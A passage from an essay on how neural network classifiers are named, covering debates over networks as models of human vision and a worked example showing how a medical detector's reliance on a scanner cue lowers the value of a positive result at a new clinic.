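Researchers also use human names when they describe networks as models of human vision. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues object that a network can predict people's answers without arriving at them the way people do. They borrow the example of a digital clock, which can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock even though the two have different mechanisms.

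Much of the evidence that networks are human-like comes from benchmarks such as Brain-Score, which rates networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. Some of its data come from an experiment that compared photographs with line drawings to test the role of shape. Brain-Score averages over the two kinds of image, so the score doesn't show whether shape mattered. Bowers and colleagues want controlled experiments that a wrong model would be likely to fail.

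Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes such a test. A network classified objects as well as people did until researchers rearranged the parts, for example by putting the upper part below the lower one. People changed their answers but the network did not, apparently because it had learned the parts and not the relation between them.

In a published response, Schrimpf and others complain that Bowers and colleagues offer no better model and avoid public benchmarks. The lack of a better model is a reason to keep using networks in research, but it does not make them human-like. Wichmann (*Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, 2023) accepts that networks fail many psychological tests but notes that some now rely mainly on shape, as people do. A list of failures can become outdated, although a higher shape bias is only one kind of agreement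 with people.

Another reply is that concepts don't require human-like processing. Freiesleben holds that having a concept means being able to sort things competently, including new ones. Similarly, two clocks that work differently are both clocks because they both tell the time.

This is a strong argument for output names, but a classifier's mechanism still affects where its sorting will fail. Some electric clocks keep time by counting the cycles of the mains supply. One built for 60 cycles per second loses ten minutes every hour in a country with 50. A person who had only compared it with other clocks at home could not have predicted this. If nobody knows how a classifier works, its name is reliable only within the range of conditions someone has tested.

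### What a positive answer is worth at a new clinic

Suppose a detector is right in 95% of ordinary test cases. A cue, such as a mark left by one scanner, accompanies the condition in 90% of training cases but only 50% at a new clinic. To calculate what a positive answer means there, some assumptions are necessary:

- The cue is absent in 90% of the training cases without the condition, but in only 50% of such cases at the clinic. The test cases resemble the training cases.
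- The detector has accuracy *a* when the cue and condition agree (both present or both absent) and accuracy *b* when they conflict. These figures are the same for people with and without the condition, and they stay the same at the clinic.
- One in ten people at the clinic has the condition.

The ordinary test result then means that

0.9*a* + 0.1*b* = 0.95,

while accuracy at the clinic is

*A* = 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*.

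Many combinations of *a* and *b* fit the first equation. Since *a* cannot exceed 100%, *b* must be at least 50%. The chance that a person with a positive result has the condition is

0.1*A* / [0.1*A* + 0.9(1 − *A*)].

| Reliance on the cue | *a* | *b* | Accuracy at the clinic | Positive answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 95% | 68% |
| Moderate | 98% | 68% | 83% | 35% |
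| The most that fits the test result | 100% | 50% | 75% | 25% |

All three detectors score the same on the ordinary test. If half the people in that test had the condition, 95% of positive answers would be right. In the first row, this share falls to 68% only because the condition is rarer at the clinic. The further fall to 25% comes from the cue.

With the greatest reliance on the cue, the detector would flag 300 of every 1,000 people at the clinic, and 75 of those flagged would have the condition. Among the 275 flagged people with the cue, 50 (18%) would have the condition, compared with all 25 flagged people without the cue. A doctor who knew about the cue could therefore interpret a positive result very differently depending on whether the patient had the cue.

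The engineer can estimate *a* and *b* before the detector reaches the clinic if someone has identified the cue and recorded it for each case. In a test set of 400 people, about 40 would be conflicts. If the detector got 38 of these right, it would probably depend little on the cue, while 20 right would put it close to the last row of the table. Only cases from the clinic can show whether *a* and *b* stay the same there. Until that is checked, "flagged for further testing" is a more accurate name for a positive answer than "has the condition".

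### Evidence for each name

A narrower name states what someone has measured without implying the rest.

| Name | Least evidence that would justify it | Narrower name until then |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" (output class) | High accuracy with and without each likely accompanying cue, for dogs and for other animals, including photographs from a new source | "Resembles the pictures labelled 'dog' in this collection" |
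| "Alzheimer's disease" (output class) | High accuracy when patients and healthy people are recorded in the same conditions, at a clinic that supplied no training data | "Resembles the patients' recordings in this collection" |
| "Dog-ear detector" (internal feature) | Strong responses to dogs' ears in new pictures, and weak responses to the same dogs with their ears hidden and to other things | "Feature most active on these pictures of dogs' heads" |
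| "The feature the model uses to recognise dogs" (internal feature) | All of the evidence for the detector, plus a larger loss of accuracy on dogs than on other classes when researchers remove the feature | "Feature that is active when the model answers 'dog'" |
| "Recognises emotion from the voice" (task) | Correct answers when the same sentence is spoken in different tones, including in spontaneous speech | "Classifies the emotion suggested by the words" |
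| "Sees as people do" (task) | The same changes in answers as people across several controlled experiments | "Predicts people's answers on these images" |
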